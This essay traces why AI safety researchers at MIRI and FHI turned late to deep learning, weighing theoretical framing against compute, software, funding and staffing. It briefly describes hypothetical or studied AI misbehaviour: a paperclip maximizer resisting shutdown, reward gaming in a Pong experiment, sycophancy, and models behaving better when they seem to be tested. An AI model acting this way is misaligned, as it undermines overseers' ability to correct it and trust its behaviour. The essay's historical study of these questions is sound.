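# Why AI safety researchers turned late to deep learning: explanations other than theoretical framing

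## The delay and the competing explanations

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Engineers train these networks on examples rather than writing their behaviour by hand. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs come close to the right answers. The idea goes back decades, but it became the leading method in AI only after 2012. By then a few people were already researching how to reduce the risk that advanced AI would cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction. Most of these safety researchers did little work on neural networks until the second half of the 2010s, and the reasons are still disputed.

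In 2014 almost all AI safety researchers worked at two institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, under another name, to build safe advanced AI itself. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom and closed in 2024. It studied large questions about humanity's prospects, including AI, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both institutes' concerns to a wide audience.

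Both pictured advanced AI as a utility maximizer, an idealized agent that gives every possible outcome a fixed score and picks the action with the highest expected score. An action's expected score is the sum of the scores of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if the agent takes that action. Such an agent would choose an even chance of 10 points or nothing over a sure 4 points, because the gamble's expected score is 5.

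Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, retells Bostrom's example of how maximizing a score can go wrong. A superintelligent system is scored on the number of paperclips it makes. It can raise its score by turning the Earth into a paperclip factory, and also by stopping anyone who tries to switch it off, because it makes no paperclips while it is off. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the machine works inside, and Bostrom deliberately defined superintelligence without reference to any method of building it. The picture was not confined to two small institutes, since AI research at large, as Burden notes, had been moving toward models of rational agents that maximize expected value.

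### Dating the lag

The usual starting point is an image-recognition contest in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017; a reprint of the original paper) describes AlexNet, a network with 60 million adjustable numbers, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A variant of AlexNet won the contest. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

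More than two years later, on 23 December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented the institute's research plan. In the plan itself, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out six topics, most of them mathematical, such as how an idealized agent should choose and how it should assign probabilities to logical statements it has not had time to check. They argue that nobody has fully specified the maximizer's rule, the seemingly obvious answer to the first question, because the agent would have to know what would happen if it took actions it will never take. They do not mention neural networks or deep learning. The closest they come is to remark that a rule for recognizing cats in pictures is hard to write down but can be learned by a system, and that machines might learn human values from data in a similar way.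 The agenda was later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and "agent foundations" became the name for this line of research on idealized reasoning and decision-making.

The first joint papers by AI safety and machine learning researchers appeared in 2016 and 2017, and the best known is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. MIRI also produced a second agenda in 2016 (Taylor 2016), which set out eight areas of research on advanced machine learning systems. Many of these areas already interested the wider field. *What just happened?* (2026), a history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes a partial shift toward empirical work around this time, as OpenAI opened and the foundation Open Philanthropy became active in the field.

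A much larger turn followed around 2020. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, recalls in the memoir *Diary of a Doomer* (2026) that safety work based on current methods grew slowly for some years and then surged. Large language models had made it obvious that getting a model to do what people want is hard, and had made solving that problem commercially important.

The lag is the time from AlexNet to the point at which most technical safety work dealt with neural networks, around 2020 judging by these markers. Its length depends a lot on the endpoints chosen, since AlexNet to 2020 is eight years, while MIRI's first technical agenda to the first joint papers is less than two.

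One attempt to measure the change is a dataset, published in 2026, of 323 foundings, papers, grants and public statements in the field from 2005 to June 2026. Foundations and strategy, which covers agent foundations and broad reasoning about long-run risk, falls from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety work rises to about 60%. The compiler warns that the counts reflect what was collected, with recent years covered in far more detail, and that money and publications are better guides to real activity.

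The early figure needs even more caution. The first period has only nine events, so 67% means six of them. Every event before 2013 is the founding of an organization rather than a paper, so the early data record which institutes existed but almost nothing about what their staff studied. The late figure, 6%, is about five of the 82 events in the last period, excluding grants. On this count, the number of events in foundations and strategy stayed roughly the same while the rest of the field grew much larger.

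### Late compared with whom?

Most of the AI field had not turned to deep learning by 2012 either. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers believed that people had to design such systems carefully by hand. Krueger, in an earlier part of *Diary of a Doomer*, remembers a short lecture on deep learning in 2009 that ended with the conventional wisdom that it didn't work. Even in 2012 and 2013, only a handful of research groups pursued it.

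That excuse weakens with every year after AlexNet. By December 2014, a research plan for advanced AI that left out neural networks omitted the method behind the most striking recent results. But labelling photographs is far from general AI (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, and the belief that larger networks would lead to AGI spread much later. According to *What just happened?*, when the safety researcher Jan Leike argued at DeepMind in 2019 that AGI might be about six years off, almost nobody there apart from the co-founder Shane Legg was sympathetic. A safety researcher who ignored neural networks in 2014 was behind the computer vision community, but it is much less clear that they were behind anyone in judging where AGI would come from.

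Deep learning researchers were at least as late to safety as safety researchers were to deep learning. Krueger joined the University of Montreal, then one of the main centres of deep learning, in 2013, expecting to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not really considered the question. Mostly, they had not considered it. Krueger knows of only one person, Owain Evans, who had entered AI earlier largely out of worry about extinction.

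The technical work that Soares and Fallenstein cite as under way in 2014 comes repeatedly from the same few people, namely Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Stuart Armstrong, Abram Demski, and Soares and Fallenstein themselves. In a group of ten, three people choosing differently would shift the share of work on neural networks by thirty percentage points. A pattern among so few people may not need a general explanation. It could result from what one founder found interesting, or whom a graduate student happened to meet.

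The later turn involved far more people, but many of them were new to safety. Christiano, who had written several agent foundations papers, moved toward work on neural networks and became its main public advocate. Dario Amodei, the lead author of *Concrete Problems*, was still new to safety when it was published, as *What just happened?* points out. The reason Christiano changed direction may not explain why Amodei entered the field. The share of research on neural networks can rise because existing researchers change direction or because new ones arrive, but only people like Christiano give direct evidence about what had been holding the early researchers back.

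### Framing and its rivals

The framing explanation holds that picturing advanced AI as a utility maximizer made deep learning look irrelevant to safety. If the danger lies in how a maximizer pursues its score, researchers need to find a score that is safe to maximize and a design that reliably pursues it, and both look like problems for mathematics and philosophy. A network that labels photographs has no preferences about the state of the world, so experiments on it would seem to teach little about the danger. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, an essay from about ten years after Bostrom's book, makes the historical case that concern about AI took shape when people could barely imagine general intelligence that was not some kind of maximizer. Its best example is Bostrom's sketch of automated programming, in which the programmer must give the machine a formal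 criterion of success, whereas people now ask language models for code in ordinary English. A commenter on the same essay, under the title *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment*, replies that the old arguments apply to any system able to act on the world as autonomously and capably as people do, whatever its design. The reply may well be right about the danger, but it also shows how framing could steer research, since someone who thinks the conclusion holds for every capable system has little reason to study any particular one.

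The essay is about high estimates of the chance of doom, and applying it to the choice of research topics is a further inference. Krueger's case shows how hard that inference is to check. Krueger was never quite convinced that superintelligent systems would necessarily want to take over, and went straight into deep learning, as the framing explanation predicts. But Krueger was also a prospective graduate student who had not yet chosen a discipline, had no research programme to abandon, and happened to sign up for Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks in the year of AlexNet.

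The rival explanations run as follows:

- Experiments on neural networks required processing power, or compute, and access to trained models, and small nonprofits had little of either.
- Safety groups had too little money for machine learning research until large donors arrived.
- Few safety researchers knew machine learning, and few held the university posts from which they could have trained others.
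- Mainstream researchers dismissed talk of extinction, so a machine learning researcher who took up safety put a career at risk.
- Deep learning was one candidate among several for the route to AGI, and a reasonable person could doubt it for most of the decade.
- Safety groups chose theory on purpose, because they thought it had to come first or because they did not want to speed AI up.

Several of these explanations can be true together, and most are plainly true as descriptions. For example, MIRI did not have a large computing cluster in 2014. But this helps explain the delay only if the shortage was a binding constraint, meaning that more compute would have changed what people did. Giving graphics cards to a mathematician who wants to prove theorems about idealized agents would not change the mathematician's work.

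A shortage can explain the lag only if it limited what researchers could do, existed before they chose their work, and was followed by a change in that work when it eased. The order matters because an institute that settles on mathematics and then hires mathematicians will soon have few people able to train a neural network, and that shortage of skills results from the choice. Doubt about deep learning and a preference for theory are judgements, not shortages, but similar questions apply to them. Did people hold the view before they chose their topics, and did they change course when the evidence changed? The same questions apply to theoretical framing. It clearly meets the easiest condition, coming first, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom were reasoning about maximizers in the 2000s.

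Changes in research after a shortage eased are the most informative evidence, but also the hardest to interpret. When a field has two shortages at once, easing one may have no visible effect. Money, for example, does little for a group that can find nobody to hire. Money, colleagues, respectability and a list of practical problems also all reached the field within about two years. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists the Puerto Rico conference on AI's future and the founding of OpenAI in 2015, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI safety a focus area, the opening of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and the publication of *Concrete Problems*. A change in research after 2016 therefore fits nearly all the competing explanations. Better evidence comes from cases in which one shortage eased while the people and their theory of the danger stayed the same.

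## What experiments cost: compute, models and software from 2012 to 2019

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet, the network whose success marks the start of the lag, on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. A full training run took five to six days. The cards were a consumer gaming model that sold for roughly $500 each, so the equipment cost about $1,000, plus a computer to hold them. MIRI or FHI could easily have afforded the same equipment in 2012.

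But AlexNet was an image classifier, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of a safety experiment. The one unusually exact figure for such an experiment is from 2017.

### The price of one safety experiment

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained neural networks to play Atari games without showing them the score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that raise a numerical reward, such as the points in a game. Here a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the network's play and picked the better clip in each pair. A second network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. The researchers wanted to train systems toward goals that people can recognize but can't write down as a formula. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned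 to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

A footnote gives the costs of the Atari experiments. They ran on a rented cloud machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card, at about $700 a month. Training took about a day, so each run cost about $25 in compute. A person took about five hours to make 5,000 comparisons, which at the US minimum wage would cost about $36, more than the compute.

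Renting that machine for a year would have cost $8,400, or about 0.5% of MIRI's 2016 budget of $1.75 million. It could have produced all the paper's Atari results, which took 196 runs, in under seven months for about $4,900. The main comparison used 91 runs across seven games. Each game had one run with human labels, three runs at each of three amounts of simulated feedback, and three ordinary runs on the real score. The other 105 runs tested five altered versions of the method three times on every game.

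Researchers always do more training runs than they publish, because they spend much of their time on settings that fail. But even if all the runs together cost ten times as much as the published ones, the total would have been about 3% of MIRI's budget.

Researchers cost far more than machines, so a small nonprofit could afford the graphics card much more easily than someone who knew how to use it. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a summary of the organization's tax returns, shows that OpenAI paid John Schulman $275,000 in 2016, enough to rent the machine for more than 30 years. Schulman had led the development of the learning algorithm behind the paper's robotics experiments. OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, received $1.9 million, more than MIRI's entire budget for the year.

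These are 2017 prices, and the same experiment could not have been run in 2012 at any price, because the learning algorithms dated from 2015 and 2016. DeepMind's first paper on playing Atari games with a deep network came out only in December 2013. Simpler versions were possible. Christiano and colleagues list a long line of work on learning from human ratings and rankings that goes back to at least 2011. Some of it used simulated systems with four degrees of freedom, meaning four ways to move, while their own robots had dozens. So years before 2017, people were running experiments without deep learning on how to give a machine a goal that nobody can write down. Most of them had no connection with the two safety institutes.

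### How fast the largest experiments grew

Other experiments required far more compute than a small nonprofit could afford, and the gap grew every few months. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the compute behind well-known results in petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that taught itself to play Go, the compute used grew 300,000-fold. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the doubling time as 3.4 months, compared with about two years before 2012. A 300,000-fold increase is a little over 18 doublings, which take just over five years at the faster rate. Five years at the earlier rate would have brought roughly a sixfold increase.

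As Carey (2018) notes in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, that exponential growth was in the largest experiment of each year. Meanwhile, the cost of repeating an old result was falling. CSET reports that by 2018, better algorithms could match AlexNet's performance with 1/25 of the operations it had needed in 2012. On the original two cards, that would cut the training time from about five and a half days to about five hours. A group with a fixed budget could therefore do more every year, even as it fell further behind the largest experiments.

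Some of the best evidence of when being behind the frontier began to matter is in emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, one of its founders. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large clusters of machines were well worth having but mattered less than top people with good ideas. In June 2017, the month Christiano and colleagues released their paper, Sutskever wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. The reason given for the change was that, until shortly before then, nobody could use many graphics cards together to speed up a single experiment. A large cluster only let a company run more experiments side by side, so universities had the same "effective compute" as industry. By mid-2017 the smallest cluster that could compete was 10 to 100 times larger than before.

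At the time, Sutskever was asking for money to expand from 600 graphics cards to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million in hardware and another $5–6 million in running costs over a year. A sharp contrast between past and present helped his case. The claim that universities had kept up is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own trend, which implies that the largest runs had grown more than a thousandfold by the end of 2015. Part of the difference is that Sutskever meant the speed of a single experiment, while the trend counts the total operations in the largest runs. Still, AlexNet came from a university, and neither account suggests that only rich companies could do useful deep learning in the first four years of the lag.

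After that, costs at the frontier rose fast. OpenAI reportedly spent almost $8 million on cloud computing in 2017, more than four times MIRI's whole budget for 2016. OpenAI's tax return for 2017 is consistent with that figure but does not confirm it, since it shows $12.9 million of non-staff spending without a separate line for cloud services. The 2018 return, reproduced in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, lists $30.6 million for cloud computing, about twice what OpenAI spent on its employees.

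The cost of training language models rose in the same way slightly later. In 2018, OpenAI trained the first GPT on eight graphics cards for a month, using what it estimated was about one petaflop/s-day of compute. A nonprofit of MIRI's size could have paid for that. Two years later, GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train and, according to CSET, cost millions of dollars.

### Software and trained models

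Over the same years, programming a neural network went from a specialist skill to something a good programmer could learn from online tutorials. This mattered because cheap hardware is not much use to someone who has to write all the software from scratch. Researchers also began to share networks they had already trained.

| Year | Release | What it offered outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | Theano and Torch | Free software that works out how to adjust a network's numbers and runs on graphics cards |
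| 2013–2014 | Caffe and its "Model Zoo" | Trained image networks to download |
| 2015 | TensorFlow | Google's free software for building and training networks |
| 2016 | OpenAI Gym | One standard way to connect a learning program to games and simulated robots |
| 2017 | PyTorch | Software that made networks easier to write and debug |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | A language model to download, the smallest version in February and the largest in November |
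| 2020 | GPT-3 interface | Paid access to a much larger language model over the internet, at first by invitation |

The Caffe row matters most for the early part of the lag. From 2014, the year MIRI published its technical agenda, anyone with an ordinary computer could download a trained image network, feed it pictures and look at what happened inside, without having to train it.

The tools for reinforcement learning came later, and a shortage of software may well have caused some delay there. Christiano and colleagues built their system in TensorFlow and connected it to the games and robots through OpenAI Gym, neither of which had existed two years before. A small team trying something similar in 2014 would have had to build much of that itself, though it could have borrowed from Theano or Torch, which machine learning graduate students were already using. The extra work would have required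 months of programming rather than money for hardware.

Access to language models was a different kind of problem, because the companies controlled it. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 out of concern that people would misuse it, for example to write fake news. It never released GPT-3 for download and at first opened the interface only to selected users. Safety researchers inside OpenAI could work with these models well before anyone outside. But this shortage of access began in 2019, when most of the lag was already over, and was partly a result of caution about AI, so it can hardly have caused the earlier lack of interest.

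### Questions that had to wait for language models

Some safety questions could not be studied on any budget because they required a system that handles language well. Before capable language models existed, nobody could test whether a system follows the intent of an instruction in plain English or only its literal wording. Nor could anyone measure how often a model tells users what they want to hear, check whether its written reasoning matches how it reached an answer, or find out whether it behaves better when it appears to be taking a test. Sutskever, the research director of one of the best-funded new laboratories in the field, conceded in the email of February 2016 that work on language was going "pretty badly".

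For these topics, the compute explanation is correct, at least in the broad sense that the technology didn't exist yet. This lack held back every researcher equally, whatever they believed about utility maximizers. The explanation also fits the timing of the surge around 2020.

It does not explain why safety researchers did so little before then with the systems that existed. One or two graphics cards were enough to study how image classifiers fail on unfamiliar pictures, how tiny changes to a picture can fool them (machine learning researchers reported this in 2013), or what the units inside a network respond to. Simple game worlds were enough to study whether a learning program exploits a badly written score or interferes with its own off switch.

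A defender of the compute explanation could say that such experiments weren't worth doing because systems this simple are too unlike dangerous ones. On this view, useful experiments needed far more capable models, and early safety researchers were right to wait.

Some of them may have thought so. In that case, the obstacle was a judgement about which experiments are informative, and the price of compute matters only to someone who has already made that judgement. This explanation is also very close to the framing explanation, under which a $25 Pong player would look irrelevant even if it were free.

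The judgement was at least open to question, because the Atari experiments produced a small version of the problem the theorists worried about. In one variant, Christiano and colleagues gathered feedback only at the start of training instead of throughout, and the learned reward captured only part of what people wanted. On Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. A sceptic could fairly reply that everyone already knew this could happen, and that the hard question is what a much more capable system would do. But the experiment also showed that collecting feedback throughout training makes the failure less likely, which theory alone could not have shown.

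### A survey of AI researchers

In 2022, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues asked American AI researchers whether they felt held back by compute. They describe the survey, published in *Resource Democratization* (2024), as the first direct study of the question. They listed about 27,000 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences from 2016 to 2021, and added about 3,900 people in technical AI jobs in industry. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who completed the survey, 67% worked in universities and 29% in industry.

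Respondents to the survey each chose the project from the previous five years that they thought had contributed most to their field. Specialized knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the project's success for 90% of respondents, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and only about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had also turned down or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

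Compute still mattered to respondents, 76% of whom had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they had too little of it. More respondents strongly agreed that compute had driven AI's progress over the past decade than said so of any other factor. The heaviest users worried most about future access, especially those in academia. Academics were also more likely than people in industry to report that their needs had grown faster than their access. However, according to the summary by CSET, which carried out the survey, most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry.

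This is only indirect evidence about why safety researchers came late to deep learning. The respondents answered in 2022 about recent work, years after the lag had ended, and they were fewer than 2% of the people on the original list. More importantly, they were already working in AI, so the survey could not reach anyone whom the cost of compute had kept out.

Even among those who took part, answers about constraints depend on the work people have chosen. One respondent would have liked more compute but added, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". A mathematician at MIRI in 2014 would have reported no shortage of compute, but that answer would not have shown whether they had chosen theory because experiments were too expensive. Gelles and colleagues similarly suggest that their heavy users of compute may worry about it because they chose fields that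 use a lot of it.

A difference in access to machines also supports the compute explanation. Among the academics, 82% used machines owned by their institutions, so many of them could run experiments without paying for each one. An independent nonprofit had no university cluster to use. At $700 a month this was a small disadvantage, but it would have been larger for anyone who wanted to run dozens of experiments at once.

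The survey's ranking of people above compute does carry over to earlier years. The survey took place after a decade of very rapid growth in the compute used for leading results, when shortages should have been at their worst, and most researchers still put people first. Compute is unlikely to have been the tighter limit in 2014, when two or three graphics cards were enough for respectable work. Sutskever likewise wrote, in the OpenAI email asking for 5,000 graphics cards, that the number of smart people trying out ideas was now the bottleneck.

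### The much larger gap today

Spending has since grown much larger. The research group Epoch AI finds OpenAI's 2024 revenue and losses consistent with about $6 billion of spending on compute. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025 for cloud computing, research support and related services, according to leaked accounts described by The Deep Dive (2026). That is more than 2,000 times OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2017 and nearly 10,000 times MIRI's budget for 2016.

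Far more safety researchers work on neural networks now than in 2014, even though the gap in compute between rich companies and small groups was small then and has since widened. This is evidence that the gap was not what kept them away. Universities and nonprofits cannot train models as large as the companies' models, but they can download trained models or pay to query them. CSET's earlier report already recommended giving researchers who cannot train large models access to other people's. Outsiders now often need a company's permission to examine a model's internal workings, see its training data or test it before release, and a bigger hardware budget does not change the company's decision.

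## Safety budgets before and after large donors arrived

Salaries cost far more than hardware, and in 2014 the field could pay very few people. MIRI and FHI, which did almost all the work, spent $1.75 million between them that year. By 2016 more than 50 organizations had some kind of AI safety programme, and spending had reached about $6.56 million.

In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a 2017 guest post for AI Impacts, Farquhar estimated the field's spending year by year. The estimate for 2015 is $3.28 million. The forecast for 2017, which Farquhar called a very loose guess, is $10.5 million.

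Farquhar added up the budgets of organizations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, counting money in the year it paid for work rather than the year a donor promised it. For companies, Farquhar used a cruder method, roughly estimating from conversations with researchers how much time people in industry spent on safety, and counting each full-time researcher as $300,000 a year, including overheads and compute. At the end of 2016, DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them just hired, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each. The three companies account for about $1.6 million of the 2016 total.

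The $300,000 assumption somewhat inflates the growth in spending. Several researchers moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI in this period, and a poorly paid researcher who moved would cost about ten times as much in the estimates while perhaps doing much the same work. But halving the assumed cost would cut the 2016 total by only about $800,000, so spending would still have more than tripled in two years.

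The estimates exclude anyone working on near-term AI policy, as well as mainstream computer scientists who worked on verifying software or making networks more transparent but did not see themselves as working on AI safety. This is roughly the right boundary for explaining why safety researchers came late to deep learning, since the lag concerns people who set out to work on safety. However, it makes $1.75 million the budget of a small community and a poor guide to how much money existed for studying the reliability of neural networks.

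### What MIRI could afford

MIRI spent about $950,000 in 2014. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives $1.65 million for 2015, $1.75 million for 2016 and a planned $2.1–2.5 million for 2017. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, so its 2016 budget came to $250,000 per fellow, though the money also paid for contractors, workshops and administration.

The same budget would have paid for just under six industry researchers at $300,000 each, with nothing left for an office or anyone to run it. That is not drastically fewer people, but the gap was much wider for people who could have led a deep learning team. If overheads brought the cost of each one to twice Schulman's salary at OpenAI, MIRI's whole budget would have covered three.

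Graduate students cost far less, and much of deep learning came from university groups that relied on them. At $70,000 a year each, $1.75 million would have supported 25 students for a year. But MIRI could not simply hire them, because students need a university and a professor to supervise them. The lack of academic posts therefore made a small budget more limiting for an independent nonprofit.

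MIRI was also not spending all its money. In 2016 its income was $2.29 million, about half a million more than its budget, and it spent slightly less than projected because it hired fewer new researchers than planned. Open Philanthropy found that MIRI had $2.4–2.6 million in reserve, more than a year's expenses. A group that depends on donations has good reason to keep a reserve, and MIRI still described itself as short of funds. Its director, Nate Soares, said he would stop spending extra time on fundraising only when MIRI had a budget of $3–4 million and two years of reserves. That budget would have paid for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones.

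Money probably limited MIRI's size, but it is much harder to see how it determined what MIRI studied. An organization that could hire another mathematician could usually have hired a junior machine learning researcher instead. MIRI's budget rose by $700,000 between 2014 and 2015, enough for two researchers even at industry rates. But its view of the problem had not changed, and the next two research fellows it hired, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, also did theoretical work, on game theory and on probabilities for mathematical statements.

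The money explanation fits the years before 2014 even less well. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were key funders of the early field. MIRI turned to full-time technical research only in 2013. For several years before that, it mainly wrote for the public, tried to persuade influential people and helped run a conference called the Singularity Summit. With a larger budget in 2012, it might well have done more of the same work.

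### The first grants to mainstream academics

The first large sum for university researchers came in 2015. After a conference in Puerto Rico that January, Elon Musk gave $10 million to its organizer, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit run by volunteers. The institute invited research proposals, and nearly 300 teams applied.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Musk's money could cover only $6 million of grants in this round. Open Philanthropy thought some good proposals would miss out, so it added $1,186,000. The Future of Life Institute funded 37 projects, including one at MIRI and work by Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Owain Evans at Oxford and Paul Christiano on how machines could learn what people value. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon received money to make AI systems explain their decisions, and a team at Georgia Tech studied how to tell when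 a deep network is about to be wrong. Other grants went to economics, autonomous weapons and policy.

Deep learning was still somewhat under-represented, and Open Philanthropy suggested that the size of the grants was part of the reason. The organizers had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly because the grants were too small to justify the work of applying, though Open Philanthropy did not get to ask the applicants why.

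In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy expressed surprise at how cheap many of the projects were. Many ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than the foundation expected one graduate student to cost. The average across all projects was similar, at about $65,000 per project per year ($7.2 million over 37 projects and three years). Grants of that size gave a deep learning professor little reason to change direction when companies were bidding for the lab's students.

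This is some of the best evidence that money mattered, and it concerns the size of each grant more than the total amount. Seven large grants might have attracted a few deep learning groups, which the 37 small grants did not do.

The round also shows how hard it is to get researchers to change topics by funding them. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that mentioned safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. Eight grants went to people and groups already in the effective altruism community, which tries to do the most good with its money and time and took AI risk seriously early on. They would probably have pursued similar projects without the money. But the foundation judged nine projects promising and unlikely to have happened otherwise, and another four especially likely to help the field grow, though it had not examined any of them in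 depth.

### Open Philanthropy becomes the main funder

Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016. Karnofsky, its executive director, announced the decision in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He knew of no other private funder of similar size focused on the problem except Musk, who was by then putting effort and money into OpenAI. But Karnofsky did not expect money to be the main difficulty. Senior staff time was scarcer, the foundation was not sure it would find any very large grants to make that year, and few people at the existing safety groups had much experience with mainstream machine learning.

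A grant-by-grant list that riceissa (2017) compiled shows five AI awards in 2016:

- $5,555,550 to Berkeley for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, under Stuart Russell
- $500,000 to MIRI
- $264,525 to George Mason University, for the economist Robin Hanson to study how AI might develop
- $199,000 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group
- $32,000 to AI Impacts

With a later top-up of $12,910 for Hanson, the awards total $6.56 million. By coincidence, Farquhar's estimate of the whole field's spending in 2016 is the same amount. That estimate covers what dozens of organizations spent that year, while the awards are what a single donor promised. For example, the Berkeley grant covered five years, and the new centre spent only about $50,000 of it in 2016.

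| Year | Spending by the whole field | MIRI's budget | Open Philanthropy's AI awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | $0.95 million | None |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | $1.65 million | $1.19 million |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | $1.75 million | $6.56 million |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | $2.1–2.5 million (planned) | About $40 million, including $30 million for OpenAI |

Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, put Open Philanthropy's AI grants for 2017 at about $40 million, of which $30 million went to OpenAI. Counting the whole $30 million as 2017 spending on safety research would make the field look several times larger than it was, because the grant was paid at $10 million a year for three years and most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than from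 the money, since Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work.

The other grants total about $12.5 million. MIRI received $3.75 million. About $2.75 million went to machine learning researchers at Berkeley and Stanford, and $2.4 million to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, one of the main deep learning centres. FHI received $2 million and UCLA's law school $1.5 million. Even excluding OpenAI, the foundation was now giving more to university machine learning groups than to MIRI.

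### Did the money come first?

Safety researchers began moving toward machine learning before most of this money arrived. MIRI announced its machine learning agenda in May 2016, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June. Open Philanthropy's awards to MIRI and Berkeley followed in August. The Future of Life Institute had made its grants earlier, but the recipients had only begun to spend them. Much of the early safety work on neural networks took place at OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, which paid the researchers' salaries.

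After that, money and people arrived together, and it is difficult to say which brought the other. Money most clearly made a difference at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not have announced a safety research centre there without substantial new funding, because his existing grants were mostly committed. He estimated that the centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. But several of its proposed topics concerned the structure of human values, so the grant did more to establish a university base for safety research than to move the field towards deep learning.

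Early in 2017, Farquhar noted that the field would spend less if the new academic centres were slow to hire, and called for more effort to develop senior AI researchers who could take up the *Concrete Problems* agenda. Both points suggest that by then a shortage of people could limit the field even where it had money.

### The review of MIRI's research

Donors could also have changed what researchers worked on by refusing to fund some kinds of research. Open Philanthropy came close to this in 2016, when it considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers.

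Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and received five, all on agent foundations. The reviewers included four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, as well as seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside the foundation. Daniel Dewey, who ran the foundation's AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safety. The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", although one paper stood out as a technical achievement. The advisers thought a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce the equivalent of all five results in one to three years.

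Their view of the topic mattered more for MIRI's direction. Their strong consensus was that work on agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to AI as transformative as the industrial revolution. The foundation also worried that MIRI's staff, except a recent hire, Jessica Taylor, had very little practical experience of machine learning. It gave $500,000 for one year instead of the larger sum.

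All four advisers had co-written *Concrete Problems*, so they were hardly neutral about what safety research should look like. But Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest and had worked with MIRI, was the most optimistic of them about MIRI's research. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. This may be true, but it leaves a donor with no easy way to tell whether MIRI had made progress.

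Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be built on logic. MIRI used logic because it was the simplest setting for studying how a system should reason about facts it has not had time to work out. Soares traced most of the disagreement to how hard it would be to make a very capable system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and how easily basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first. Neither question concerns money, and MIRI defended theory as the right choice rather than as the best it could afford.

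The grant gave MIRI a reason to do more machine learning. One argument for it was that some MIRI staff had begun working on the new machine learning agenda, and impressive results from that work were one of several ways to earn renewed support after two years. MIRI (2016) called the award its largest grant to date and said it would support both agendas. But MIRI had announced the machine learning agenda months earlier, so the grant cannot have caused it. Talks with the foundation's staff had been going on for years and might have had some influence, but the dates alone are not enough to tell whether they did.

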